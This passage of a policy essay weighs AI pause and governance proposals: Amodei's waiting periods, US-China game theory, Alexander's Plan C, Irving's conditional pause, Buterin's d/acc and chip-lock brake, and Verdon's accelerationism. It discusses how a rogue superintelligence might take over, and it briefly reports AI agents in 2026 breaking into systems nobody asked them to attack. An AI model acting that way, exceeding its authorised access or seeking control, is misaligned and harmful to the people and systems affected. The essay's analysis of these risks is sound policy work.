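### How much time a delay buys

Anthropic delayed one stage of training for one model by six weeks, while the rest of its research went on. According to Lifland, the AI Futures Project's model suggests that this delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, although he thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

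Lifland was more impressed by another of Amodei's ideas, a waiting period between finishing a new model and using it to develop better ones. Anthropic will wait 14 days as an experiment. If it did so throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, the forecasting model predicts that full automation of that research would come about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days at first, which would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by 3.5 to 5 months. Repeated waits have more effect than a single late start because each generation of models helps build the next, so the delays add up.

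These estimates are very uncertain, but they weaken both the objection about rivals and the praise for Anthropic. If the six-week delay hardly slows the approach to dangerous AI, it also gives competitors little time to catch up. Anthropic may still lose sales, since customers will get its next model later. A five-month wait would be a more serious sacrifice. It would use up most of a six-month lead over China and more than a typical lead over another American company, so Amodei has good reason to want a law that binds his competitors too.

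### Whether the rival would keep racing

Lifland disagrees with Amodei about how much time people need. He thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, not one or two, and that the American lead is "nowhere near that long". He therefore wants to stop research before the talks with China, both to gain time and to show Beijing that Washington is serious. If the talks failed, the United States would cautiously resume its own work while trying to slow China down, a fallback that the AI Futures Project calls Plan B.

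A government that stops before the talks has less to offer in them, and every month of talks reduces its lead, so the other side may want to drag them out. A deadline would limit the damage. With a nine-month lead, the United States could pause for three months and still be about six months ahead if China refused. Some people who fear AI would prefer to save those months for later, when the models are more dangerous and researchers can learn more from studying them. American efforts to hold China back, the fallback if the talks fail, also make the negotiations harder, because Chinese officials might see them as proof that the talks are a trick.

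China might also slow down without a treaty. Some Chinese companies train their models partly on the output of American ones, a practice known as distillation. One reader who discussed Anthropic's delay thought Chinese developers were starting to fall behind because OpenAI and Anthropic had made this harder. If so, China's progress depends partly on American progress and would slow if American companies stopped. It would not stop entirely, because Chinese companies can also do original research.

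In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both countries. Whether a government would agree depends on how dangerous it thinks AI is. Suppose a government values winning the race at 100, mutual restraint at 60, losing at 20, and a catastrophe at 0. If both countries race, each has an even chance of winning. The table shows the government's expected value at two levels of catastrophic risk, assuming that any race carries that risk.

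| What happens | Race ends in catastrophe 20% of the time | Race ends in catastrophe 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Both countries hold back | 60 | 60 |
| It races while the rival holds back | 80 | 50 |
| Both race | 48 | 30 |
| It holds back while the rival races | 16 | 10 |

At a risk of 20 per cent, both countries do better by holding back than by racing each other, but each does better still by racing while the other holds back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Slowing down alone does not change the rival's incentives, so the two governments need inspections and penalties. At a risk of 50 per cent, each country races only if it fears the other will. A government can then help by slowing down first, because this gives the other a reason to trust it.

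With these values, the change comes at a risk of 40 per cent. Amodei has put the chance that things go very badly at about 15 to 25 per cent, according to a reader of StanislavKrym's post. A Chinese leader who agreed with him might be tempted to keep developing AI during an American pause, but one who agreed with Yudkowsky would not. Accelerationists are therefore right to doubt that setting a good example would be enough, but their argument weakens as more people in Beijing come to fear AI.

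The AI Futures Project would want any deal to spread power as well as slow development. In its scenario *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), governments delay superintelligence until 2040, all AI research becomes public, and dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. Countries also deliberately make it possible to destroy each other's AI computing power. *AI 2040* presents this "Plan A" as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the story, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without decisive action by the American and Chinese governments.

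The group had earlier predicted that the race would end in either human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. Its plan is meant to prevent both, which sets it apart from MIRI's draft treaty, which would ban the publication of much AI research. Open research makes it harder for one company or government to get far ahead in secret, but it also gives useful ideas to anyone who wants to cheat, so states would have to rely more on controlling chips.

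### Alexander's Plan A and Plan C

Alexander's essay "Against SURA" started a public quarrel among safety advocates in November 2026 over what to do if no deal comes. SURA, short for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness", is his name for the view that people who fear superintelligence should have nothing to do with building it. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes his definition in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. Under SURA, a company that takes the danger seriously must stop even if it expects the race to continue without it. Its worried employees should resign, including those who work on alignment, and a worried country should ban or heavily restrict AI even if China carries on.

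Alexander calls any plan for a global pause, including the one in *AI 2040*, Plan A, and nearly everything else Plan C. Plan A is his first choice. In the version of Plan C he wants to keep available, the companies that care most about alignment stay in the race and get as far ahead as they can. When AI is about to become really dangerous, they pause among themselves and put all their effort into making one system safe. They release it at the last moment before less careful companies catch up.

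Alexander supports Plan A but thinks it will probably fail, so Plan C succeeds in a large share of the futures in which humanity survives. Persuading the most careful companies to close, or their best safety researchers to leave, makes Plan C less likely to work. He thinks this is worth doing only for someone who accepts some combination of four claims: that alignment is nearly hopeless in a race, that racing is wrong whatever the consequences, that the careful companies are leaving less time by speeding everyone up, and that resignations help bring about a pause.

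Mowshowitz agrees that Plan C might have to save humanity, and calls this Alexander's strongest point. But he thinks that anyone building something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason not to stop. He considers it obvious that people who leave the leading companies and warn of the danger have an effect. He says extreme forms of SURA could damage Plan C, but he expects reasonable forms to help even that plan, though he isn't sure. He thinks the world should prepare for both plans, but that it is reasonable for one person or group to work on just one.

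The economics blogger Nicholas Decker took Alexander's side in *Three Points About AI Safety* (Decker, 2026). He argues that precautions take money and time, which companies can spare only if they have a lead over their competitors and some market power. If the leaders paused, he says, others would catch up and take more risks. He also sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within the next three years. If he is right, a pause would be less urgent during that period, and governments would have some time to negotiate one. Mechanize, an AI company, sponsored the essay, though Decker says his views are independent.

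### Irving's conditional pause

Geoffrey Irving thinks Alexander argued against a weak version of a unilateral pause. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) proposes that one leading company, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, announce that it has stopped training frontier models, and perhaps also stopped smaller experiments meant to make AI more capable. If this didn't lead others to pause, the company would resume. In the meantime, it would move its researchers to alignment and product improvement instead of dismissing them, so it could keep earning money and still have a team ready to continue.

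A company acting alone can also define the pause to suit how it already organises its work, which is much simpler than negotiating a definition with competitors. It could then adapt the rules as others joined.

Each company could instead promise to pause if the others do. Irving doubts that this would be easier, even though no company has to go first. A company that made this promise would later have to judge whether its competitors had really stopped, using ambiguous evidence about their behaviour and intentions. Companies seldom act on that kind of evidence, he says, and none will pause if all of them are waiting for proof.

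A commenter on StanislavKrym's post imagined a company that sees an 80 per cent chance of a good outcome if it builds superintelligence first and a 60 per cent chance if somebody else does. The commenter concluded that stopping alone would be a bad bet for that company. If it has an even chance of finishing first, racing gives a 70 per cent chance of a good outcome, compared with 60 per cent for dropping out.

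Now suppose that a mutual pause would raise the chance of a good outcome to 90 per cent, and that nobody will pause unless this company goes first. Stopping for good is the better choice only if it has more than a one-in-three chance of persuading the others. Suppose instead that the company stops for a few months, and that its chance of winning falls from 50 to 40 per cent if it has to resume. The chance of a good outcome is then still 68 per cent if nobody joins, so a temporary stop is worth trying if the chance that others follow is above about 9 per cent.

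The numbers are invented, but they show why Irving's proposal is much easier to defend than SURA. A company following his proposal would risk part of its lead, rather than give up the race as it would under SURA. The difference shrinks if rivals are so close that a delay of a few months would put the company out of contention, or if investors abandon it as soon as it stops.

The result also depends on how much more careful the company thinks it is than its rivals. If it put their chance of getting things right at 78 per cent instead of 60, even stopping for good would be worthwhile given a one-in-twelve chance of persuading them. Every company in the race can believe that it is more careful than the others, though they cannot all be right.

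### Whether Plan C differs from racing for dominance

Vitalik Buterin (2026) attacks Plan C on these grounds in *Contra Scott on SURA*. He compares Alexander's essay with a post by an American technology entrepreneur, which he calls openly domineering and jingoistic. He finds Alexander's tone wise and careful by comparison, but thinks the two plans amount to the same thing in practice. In both, the people who consider themselves good hurry to build powerful AI before the people they consider bad do.

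Buterin replies to Alexander with a distinction from Alexander's own earlier writing, between symmetric weapons such as violence, which work equally well for good and bad people, and asymmetric ones such as logical argument, which work better for people who are right. Buterin argues that getting ahead in AI is a symmetric weapon. Chinese officials who believe that American dominance would be a disaster could follow Plan C as easily as Anthropic could, and with the same sincerity. He thinks most conflicts may have people on both sides with good reason to believe they are right.

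He blames a change among AI thinkers in the San Francisco Bay Area, who he believes used to look for rules everyone could live with and now look for ways a small coalition can win. He has some sympathy for Chinese and other developers of open-weight models, and dislikes hearing people call them "distillation attackers". He says it is natural for someone who expects AI to be as important as the industrial revolution, but not to take over the world, to want everyone to share it instead of letting a few people in one country decide who counts as a second-class citizen.

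Alexander replied that his first choice is still a pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the most careful companies. If both fail, he doesn't think the better side should surrender. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes his comparisons. Alexander thinks war is evil, but he would not ask good people to desert the Ukrainian army. He would like every country to give up its nuclear weapons, but he would not want one country to do so alone while its enemies keep theirs.

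Ben Pace, who helps run LessWrong, offers other comparisons. In one, drug cartels in Mexico are preparing to overthrow the government, and a group of citizens raises a militia to overthrow it first, promising to arrest the cartels and then restore democracy. Pace asks whether the government, if it stops the cartels, should reward the militia or arrest its members too. In another, a company that works on AI safety decides to build a doomsday device because a competitor is building one and its own staff are more upstanding.

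The right comparison depends on whether the careful company could control what it builds. If it couldn't, Alexander's examples fail, because an army can defend a country without destroying it, while an uncontrolled superintelligence would harm everyone, including the winner of the race. If it could, Pace's militia is the better comparison. Ukraine's soldiers are defending a government that voters can replace, but a company with a controllable superintelligence would hold power that nobody had given it, and everyone else would have to trust it to give that power up.

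Alexander's argument is still strong against people who offer no alternative. If a reckless company is going to build superintelligence anyway, a careful company doesn't help the victims by refusing to build it. Buterin's objection doesn't solve that problem, but it shows that Plan C needs both a good winner and checks on that winner.

### Who holds the lead

Under Plan C, a company that is a month ahead of its rivals can spend that month on safety, and it can't dominate anyone for long. A two-year lead gives it time to be careful but also much more opportunity to take control. A safety advocate who wants the careful company to have more time is therefore asking for a longer lead, which is close to what Verdon fears.

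The lead may be short. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (2026), CA23, a pseudonymous critic on LessWrong, expects Anthropic to have less than a month to spend on safety when it matters most. CA23 infers from the company's behaviour that it plans to race to the most capable AI it can control, pause to do alignment research, and then gamble on a "pivotal act". The term usually means a drastic step that the first people with powerful AI take to prevent anyone else from building a dangerous one. Such an act might save humanity if it worked, but a private company would have decided, without asking anybody, what everyone else may build.

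Amodei has not announced any such plan. He writes that his "Race to the Top" means setting an example that competitors feel pressure to copy, not building safe AI before others can build unsafe AI. For instance, when people turn down another company to join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell that company why. He admits that this works best for the company in front, and that being in front speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic's example encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as to adopt its precautions, and that those precautions are still woefully inadequate. By Amodei's account, a company in second place can also set an example, though a less powerful one, so a company that wants to set one does not have to be in front.

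Other critics are more worried about who would control a slowdown. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that competition for money makes AI more dangerous, but asks why the industry should police itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed to slow it, and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Sam Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably to the proposal. An agreement between the leading companies to limit progress, with the government's help, closely resembles the cartel that accelerationists warn about, even if everyone involved sincerely wants to prevent a disaster.

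Amodei's later proposals would give more of the power to the government, which could block a company from releasing a model, or from training or using one internally, if the risk to the public were unacceptable. The government would have to follow a fixed procedure to avoid arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland supports this despite what he calls "many huge problems", because he trusts the companies even less than the government to weigh the danger of their own work. Officials could abuse this power, but voters can replace a government more easily than they can replace the head of a company.

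The third condition, a lasting advantage for the winner, makes both sides' plans dangerous. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and this did not give it permanent control of the world. But AI, unlike a bomb, could improve itself, which might turn a lead of a few months into one that nobody can close. If that happens, the winner could rule everyone else, whether it is the Chinese Communist Party, an American president or a company in San Francisco. Rule by an unaccountable American company would still be tyranny, even if it might be much better than rule by Xi Jinping's party.

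If AI doesn't give the winner a lasting advantage, a country that slows down for a year can recover. Verdon forecasts that no company will suddenly leap ahead, which makes fast development look safer but also makes coming second look less disastrous. Buterin's programme, d/acc, is meant to make everyone less vulnerable to whoever is ahead.

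## Building defences instead of restricting AI

If everyone could block cyberattacks, stop epidemics early and recognise manipulation, it would matter less who built the most powerful AI first. Buterin's d/acc, in which the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential, is a programme for building these defences. Buterin (2023) sets it out in *My techno-optimism*, a reply to the manifesto Andreessen had published a month before. He shares Andreessen's enthusiasm for technology, but thinks people have to choose which technologies to speed up, because the profit motive alone won't lead to the right ones.

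Buterin thinks a superintelligence could kill everyone, but he also worries that AI will remove the practical limits on tyranny. Chinese emperors could not watch every village, for example, and soldiers sometimes refuse to shoot. He writes that if AI did the watching and robots did the fighting, 500 people, or even a board of five, could keep control of a whole country. He complains that far too many plans to save the world rely on giving a small group extreme power and hoping they use it wisely.

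### What to speed up

Buterin wants people to build defences that don't need a central authority to decide who is dangerous. Each kind of defence would also remove a reason for coercion.

| Area | What Buterin would speed up | What people would need less |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | Air filters, germ-killing ultraviolet lamps, sewage testing, vaccines that any country can make | Lockdowns and vaccine mandates |
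| Computers | Secure chips, safer operating systems, mathematical proofs that software does what it should | Identity checks and the pursuit of individual hackers |
| Information | Fact-checks that people of different politics both accept, prediction markets, scam warnings | Censorship |
| Infrastructure | Satellite internet, ways to live without long supply chains | Dependence on a few suppliers |

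He particularly emphasizes zero-knowledge proofs, a kind of cryptography that lets people prove one fact about themselves while revealing nothing else. For example, a voter could prove that she is a citizen who has not voted yet without showing who she is.

The list is based on a theory about why some societies are free. Buterin argues that when attack is easy, people fight each other until someone strong takes over, often by offering protection, whereas easy defence lets them leave each other alone. His favourite example is Switzerland, where mountains helped a country with weak central government survive among empires. The open steppes of Eurasia, where conquest was easy, produced the opposite result.

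This is a good answer to Verdon, who wants to put AI in everyone's hands. If everyone gets powerful weapons and nobody gets better protection, the public may ask for the kind of ruler he fears. But the geography is weaker evidence than Buterin suggests, since North Korea is mostly mountains too. A barrier that keeps out foreign armies protects whoever rules behind it, so a free society also needs defences that work against its own government. Unlike missile defence, encryption can do this. Buterin admits that people will disagree about which technologies count as defensive.

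### Nine polls on delay and monopoly

While writing the 2023 essay, Buterin asked people online whether they would rather see highly advanced AI monopolised by a single group with a ten-year head start, or delayed by ten years for everyone. He ran nine small polls across three platforms, with the monopolist being a company, a government or a multinational body. A majority chose delay in all nine, and by at least two to one in seven.

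He took this as a warning to people who want licences or a single international AI project, since hardly anyone seemed to trust any one body with that much power. He even wondered whether people would prefer a ban on extremely advanced AI research, combined with a rule that developers must publish the models they are still allowed to build.

The polls don't show what the public thinks. The voters were people who saw the question and cared enough to answer, and many of them probably followed Buterin because they already distrusted central authority. Suppose the public is evenly split, but supporters of delay are twice as likely to vote. Delay would then win by two to one, however many people voted. And if mostly the same people answered all nine polls, the results aren't nine separate pieces of evidence.

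The polls' wording matters more for the tyranny argument, because voters could not choose fast development by everyone, the option accelerationists want. Voters also didn't have to say who would enforce a ten-year delay, and accelerationists think the enforcer would become the monopolist. The polls do show that many technology enthusiasts who fear concentrated power would accept a long wait to avoid it.

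### An emergency brake

Safety advocates objected that defences take decades to build, while superintelligence might be only six years away. In *d/acc*, a follow-up to the essay, Buterin (2025) calls this the most compelling criticism he received. His first answer is legal liability, mainly for users of AI but also for the companies that develop it or offer it as a service. He would consider extending liability to the owners of any equipment that a rogue AI hijacks to cause a catastrophe, to give everybody a reason to secure their computers.

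If liability were not enough, he would accept a "soft pause", meaning the ability to cut the world's available compute by 90 to 99 per cent for one or two years at a critical moment. Manufacturers would build a lock into industrial AI chips but not consumer ones. The chips would need new digital signatures every week from three international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. The same signatures would unlock every chip in the world, so nobody could shut down a rival's data centres while keeping their own running. In December 2025 he called such a mechanism more useful than a ban on new data centres.

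A cut in computing power would stop working after about one or two years. If algorithms kept improving sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, developers would need about 1.3 years to make up for a 90 per cent cut and about 2.6 years for a 99 per cent cut. Losing most of their computers would probably slow researchers down and prolong the effect, but Buterin himself expects that in about five years a laptop will do whatever a supercomputer can do now.

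The lock would also have to be introduced years before the emergency, because it would not affect chips already sold. If the world's compute doubles every year and every new chip has a lock, it will take more than three years for locked chips to provide 90 per cent of that compute, and nearly seven for them to provide 99 per cent.

Buterin's all-or-nothing rule works well against a government that wants to exempt its own army, but it does less to prevent blackmail. Because all three bodies have to sign, anyone who captures one of them can threaten to switch off the world's data centres. If each body had a 5 per cent chance of being captured, the chance that at least one was would be 14 per cent. If two signatures out of three were enough, the chance of a malicious shutdown would fall below 1 per cent, but two bodies would then have to agree before anyone could stop a dangerous AI. Under either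 rule, the bodies could only stop machines. That power is much narrower than the surveillance Bostrom describes, and a dictator would get little use out of it after the first few weeks.

### The debate with Verdon

Buterin and Verdon debated these questions for more than an hour and a half in *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* (2026), released on 25 March by a16z crypto, the cryptocurrency arm of Andreessen's firm. The firm's main podcast carried it again in April as a16z's *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026). Both men had already publicly favoured open models and warned against leaving AI to a handful of companies or officials. They spent part of the debate on open hardware and "local intelligence", AI that runs on a person's own machine.

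An open-weight model gives people little independence if they have to rent the chips to run it, because the data centre's owner can raise the price, read what they type or cut them off. Open hardware would let outsiders inspect a chip's design for hidden controls, and perhaps let more companies make it. That would ease the bottleneck Verdon complained about to Fridman. It would also weaken Buterin's brake, which depends on most of the world's compute being in large facilities. Switching those facilities off would have less effect if people could run capable AI at home.

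In the same discussion, according to the cryptocurrency news site Coinlive, Buterin said that reaching artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can, would be safer in eight years than in four. He thought a four-year delay was worthwhile but a 400-year delay was unacceptable. Nobody alive today would live to see the end of the longer delay. At the death rate Carlsmith uses, the four-year delay would save lives on balance if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than 3 percentage points.

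Buterin doubted, however, that humanity is able to choose the eight-year path. Verdon similarly told Hsu that people don't have the power to stop progress, but unlike Verdon, Buterin still wants to have a brake ready. EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026) reports that he asked for international oversight as well as distributed defences in his recent reply to Alexander.

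### Resilience instead of non-proliferation

Some people inside the safety community have reached similar views. Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University, sat on the OpenAI board that dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023. Buterin cited the dismissal as an example of unaccountable power, because a handful of people acted on secret information and would not explain themselves. In a 2025 essay, "In Search of a Dynamist Vision for Safe Superhuman AI", Toner borrows the writer Virginia Postrel's distinction between dynamists, who trust people to experiment, compete and correct their mistakes, and stasists, who want somebody to steer society towards a known and stable result. Toner concedes that many popular ideas in AI safety are stasist and lean towards central control.

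This admission is important because Toner takes the danger seriously, and accelerationists can fairly quote it. But she wants safety advocates to come up with better proposals, not to stop worrying.

Toner had described one such proposal a few months earlier. After a leading company first gives a model some dangerous ability, there is a period, which she calls an "adaptation buffer", before anyone else can get the same ability cheaply. Like Matthew Barnett, she expects permanent controls to become more intrusive as training costs fall, so she would use the buffer to prepare. With algorithms improving sixfold a year and chips still getting cheaper, those costs fall a hundredfold in a little over two years. A leak of the model's parameters would end the buffer at once.

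In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue against non-proliferation, by which they mean any policy that tries to limit who can obtain powerful AI, such as licensing or restrictions on open models. They think such policies are hard to enforce, concentrate power and leave society depending on a few companies, so that one failure or theft could do great damage. They prefer resilience, which means making society better at preventing, absorbing and recovering from harm, whoever causes it.

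"AI as Normal Technology" argues for placing defences outside the model, using the example of phishing, in which criminals send emails that trick people into giving up passwords. A request for a persuasive email can look the same whether it comes from a salesman or a thief. The company that delivers the email can check the sender and the link, so the defence belongs there. The argument is convincing for phishing but harder to apply to a pathogen, because the first successful attack may kill millions before anyone can learn from it.

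Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI to change the world slowly, over decades, because organisations take a long time to adopt new tools. This is less reassuring if adoption is slow mainly among careful people, because attackers would then get the new tools first. A criminal gang, for example, can adopt a tool without the budget and committee that a hospital needs to install a new security system.

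### Whether defenders can keep up

Defenders have some advantages in cybersecurity. They can search their own source code before anyone else does, and fix a flaw once for millions of users. In August 2025 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the final of a contest in which automated systems searched widely used software for flaws that the organisers had planted. The systems found 54 of these flaws and repaired 43, at an average cost of about $150 a task, and they also found 18 real ones. If AI gets good enough to find nearly every flaw before release, attackers will have few left to use.

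Software that is already in use is harder to protect. In March 2017 Microsoft repaired a flaw in Windows that America's National Security Agency had discovered and kept secret for its own spying. Hackers leaked the agency's tool for exploiting it in April. In May, attackers whom the American and British governments linked to North Korea used the tool in WannaCry, a program that infected over 200,000 computers and disrupted hospitals across England. The repair had been available for two months, but many owners had not installed it. The case supports Buterin because the danger began in a government agency and the victims needed better defences. It also shows that getting a defence installed can be harder than inventing it.

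AI shortens the time defenders have to install a security update before attackers exploit the flaw it fixes. An attacker can find that flaw by comparing the old and new versions of the program, and a capable model can do this quickly. AI agents that break into systems nobody asked them to attack, as several did in 2026, can also work around the clock. So defenders will probably do well where software updates itself, and badly in factories, clinics and water plants that run on old machines.

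Defenders start further behind in biology. China published the genetic sequence of the Covid virus in January 2020, and Moderna designed its vaccine within days, but Americans had to wait about 11 months for trials and manufacturing before they could get one outside a study. Buterin wants to cut the whole process to a month. He notes that an attacker can already design a genetic sequence, order it from a laboratory and receive it within five days.

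He relies more on measures that work against any airborne disease, including ones nobody has seen before. In the follow-up, Buterin imagines a pandemic in 2042 that fizzles out because buildings filter their air and 60 per cent of people wear a mask when a pocket tester detects the virus, or stay at home when they are infected. A rough calculation suggests this could work. Suppose each infected person would normally infect three others. If filters halve that, and 60 per cent of people take precautions that cut their own transmission by 60 per cent, the number falls to

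3 × 0.5 × (1 − 0.6 × 0.6) = 0.96.

Since each case leads to less than one new case, the outbreak shrinks. With a virus as contagious as measles, where one person can infect 15, the same measures only reduce that number to 4.8, so the disease still spreads fast. Someone designing a weapon would aim for a virus that contagious, or for a disease that doesn't travel through the air. Cleaner air would therefore prevent many natural epidemics and some deliberate ones, but even with d/acc, governments would still have reason to impose a mild restriction by supervising the firms that sell DNA.

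### Who pays

A landlord who installs better air filters protects his tenants and everyone they would have infected. Suppose the filters cost $10,000 and are worth $4,000 to his tenants and $20,000 to other people. The total benefit exceeds the cost, but he won't buy them because he can recover at most $4,000 from his tenants. Most of the defences on Buterin's list have this problem, and it gets worse because Buterin wants anyone to be able to copy the designs for free. He admits that the leading projects in most of these fields are proprietary.

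Some of the money so far has come by luck. Balvi, a fund that supports open research on airborne disease, began with a windfall of Shiba Inu coins, a joke cryptocurrency, in 2021. Investors have helped a little. An investment firm advertised a programme for founders of defensive technology companies before Buterin's interview on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice. The programme offered 12 weeks of living expenses in return for an option to invest $250,000. That kind of funding may suit a company that sells security software, but it would not pay for ventilation in the world's schools.

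Buterin hopes to raise more money without central planning. Under quadratic funding, which he helped develop, a project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its donations, with a common pool making up the difference. If 25 people give $4 each, the project receives $2,500, but if one person gives $100, it receives $100. The method rewards broad support, but Buterin concedes that it easily becomes a popularity contest in which obscure but vital projects get nothing. Like quadratic funding, his newer method still needs someone to fill the pool. It asks jurors simple questions, such as which of two projects contributed more to a third, and uses competing AI models to extend their answers to thousands of cases.

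Historically, the state has usually provided this kind of defence. Buterin takes inspiration from the nineteenth-century engineers who defeated cholera by cleaning up the water supply. In London, Parliament gave a public board the powers and money to build sewers after the stink of the Thames became unbearable in 1858. The city's last cholera epidemic, in 1866, mainly struck a part of the East End that the new sewers did not yet serve. The work required taxing Londoners but not watching them individually. Defence on this scale needs a government that can raise money and write building codes. Many accelerationists would like less government than that, but it falls far short of a police state.

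### When the attacker is the AI

Better security and vaccines are mainly a response to people who misuse AI. Buterin argues that they would also help against a rogue superintelligence, because it would have to take over somehow, perhaps by hacking computers, releasing a plague or turning people against each other. Blocking the known routes would probably stop a weak or clumsy system, and might force a stronger one to act where people could notice it. But a superintelligence could look for a route that nobody had thought of, and the defenders would have to trust the AI systems they relied on.

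Buterin is also optimistic because people have solved past problems after living with them for years. London's deadly smog of 1952 led to clean air laws, and the discovery of the ozone hole led to a treaty. He describes a pattern in which one version of civilisation's technology causes a problem and the next version fixes it. That pattern would fail if an AI killed everyone, because nobody would be left to build the next version.

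Buterin acknowledges that without a world government able to stop small groups working on their own computers, someone will eventually build a superintelligence, and that people using tools with their hands will be no match for it. His long-term answer is for people to merge with AI, first through software that keeps a human involved at every step, then through brain implants, and perhaps one day by copying minds onto computers. Implants that can read and write thoughts would be very useful to a tyrant, so he wants an open-source movement, not a private company, to lead the work. Surgery on billions of people also seems unlikely to keep pace with AI that improves every few months. If superintelligence is near, Buterin's programme depends on his proposed brake on AI or some other way of gaining time.

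Many accelerationists would rather rely on a balance between many competing AIs, so that none can overpower the rest. Buterin has tried something similar on a small scale. Ethereum's community did not want any one program to run more than half of the network, and it cut the most popular program's share from over 70 per cent to under 45. Buterin says this took years of deliberate persuasion and that the market would not have done it alone. He expects a balance between superintelligent AIs to be much less stable, because the strongest could improve itself and get far ahead before there was time for persuasion.

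## AI development without restraint

Accelerationists who rely on a balance between many AIs expect competition to create and preserve it. Buterin doubts that it will. He told 80,000 Hours in 2024 that nationalising AI could produce a Big Brother nobody can escape, and that many business-as-usual paths lead there too. If he is right, rejecting regulation isn't enough to avoid tyranny. Accelerationists also have to show that fast development keeps power divided.

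### Verdon's case for competition

On the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2023, Verdon named five companies competing to build advanced AI and said, "Maintaining that dynamism is how we avoid tyranny." He argued that people with several suppliers don't have to trust any of them very much. He fears a "neural tyranny", in which very few people control the world's AI and use it to oppress everyone else. On Manifold in 2026, he called a huge gap in capabilities the greatest danger, because a company or country far ahead could predict its rivals' actions and so control them.

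In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Verdon and Bayeslord base their case on the biologist Ronald Fisher's theorem that the more the members of a population differ in fitness, the faster its average fitness rises. They infer that a society with many competing companies and cultures adapts faster than one run from the top.

Verdon also thinks central planners can't know enough. Information gets worse as it passes up a hierarchy, and he told Hsu that even a very intelligent AI could take in only a limited amount of it. Well-run companies therefore have layers of oversight. A programmer checks code throughout the day, while a manager might check on each of five subordinates once a week. Verdon compares this to error correction in quantum computers, where many local corrections work better than a central one whose failure crashes the whole machine. His example of a central failure is OpenAI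 in November 2023, when a few board members nearly destroyed the company.

Verdon expects cheap local computing to spread AI out again. As chips get more efficient, AI could move closer to its cameras and other sensors and split into small systems that communicate with each other. He told Hsu that a human brain runs on 20 watts, while Anthropic's Mythos model might need a megawatt, though he wasn't sure. If that guess is right, the model uses 50,000 times as much power as the brain, so engineers have a lot of room to improve efficiency.

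### What Fisher's theorem says

A simple version of the theorem takes only a few lines to prove. Suppose a market contains several kinds of company, each with a share *p* of the market and its own constant growth rate *f*, and let *m* be the average growth rate. A company that grows faster than average gains share at the rate

d*p*/d*t* = *p*(*f* − *m*).

Multiplying each change in share by that company's growth rate and adding them up gives the change in the average:

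d*m*/d*t* = the sum of *p*(*f* − *m*)²,

which is the variance of the growth rates. Verdon is therefore right that more variety means faster adaptation. Fisher's own theorem covers only the part of the change that natural selection causes, and a worsening environment can cancel it.

But selection also uses up variety. Suppose half of a market belongs to companies that grow by 2 per cent a year and half to companies that grow by 10 per cent. The average growth rate starts at 6 per cent and at first rises by 0.16 percentage points a year. The faster companies have 90 per cent of the market after about 27 years and 99 per cent after 57, when the average has almost stopped rising. Unless somebody keeps adding new kinds of company, the theorem describes how one kind of company takes over the market. Startups can supply the variety if the leader doesn't buy them and they can still get chips.

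The theorem also doesn't specify what counts as fitness. Verdon thinks customers decide this for AI, because developers keep running the models that people find useful, much as our ancestors turned wolves into dogs by keeping the friendly ones. This describes the chatbot market fairly well, but a dictator can run a competition too. Many historians describe Nazi Germany as a tangle of rival agencies whose officials competed to do what they thought Hitler wanted, and this rivalry made the regime more extreme.

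Verdon and Bayeslord want civilisation to capture more energy. They don't define fitness as human welfare, and they write that e/acc has "no particular allegiance" to biological life. One reader of the *Notes* compared them to a doctor who refuses to treat a woman's cancer because it is the "will of the universe" that her body should feed younger living things. The comparison makes a fair point, since people can't derive what they should want from a law about what tends to happen.

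Hsu suggested on Manifold that safety advocates would accept as much variance as possible if they could reduce the chance of a terrible outcome for humans. Verdon answered that this is impossible, because suppressing extreme events also suppresses great inventions. He compared caution to keeping one's savings out of the stock market.

An investor can put money into 100 startups and do well even if 90 of them fail, because a failed startup doesn't destroy the others. Humanity has only one civilisation, so if it takes ten gambles, each with a 10 per cent chance of ruin, it has a 35 per cent chance of surviving them all. Verdon makes a similar point when he explains why governments improve more slowly than companies. He says people can't let countries fail the way companies do, because that would be devastating for those who live there.

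### What a ruler needs to know

AI weakens the argument that central planners can't know enough to run an economy. Verdon imagined a company whose 10,000 employees all report to the chief executive. If each employee writes 500 words a day, the chief executive receives 5 million words and can read about 120,000 of them in eight hours. An AI could read them all in minutes, but it would still miss whatever nobody wrote down, and employees who used AI themselves would produce far more for it to read. Markets may therefore keep their advantage over planners.

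But a tyrant can stay in power without running an economy well. The Kim family has ruled North Korea since 1948, even though South Koreans are now more than 20 times richer on average. A ruler mainly has to notice opposition and stop it from spreading, which takes much less information than deciding how much steel to make. Inefficiency endangers a regime mostly when the regime has richer rivals, as Caplan argued about world government.

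Cheap local computing gives people more independence, but it doesn't necessarily make them more equal. If chips become a thousand times better, someone with one chip can do a thousand times as much, but so can a company with a million chips, which still has a million times as much computing power. That gap need not matter for private messages or medical advice, where a certain amount of computing is enough, but it matters a great deal if the person and the company are in conflict.

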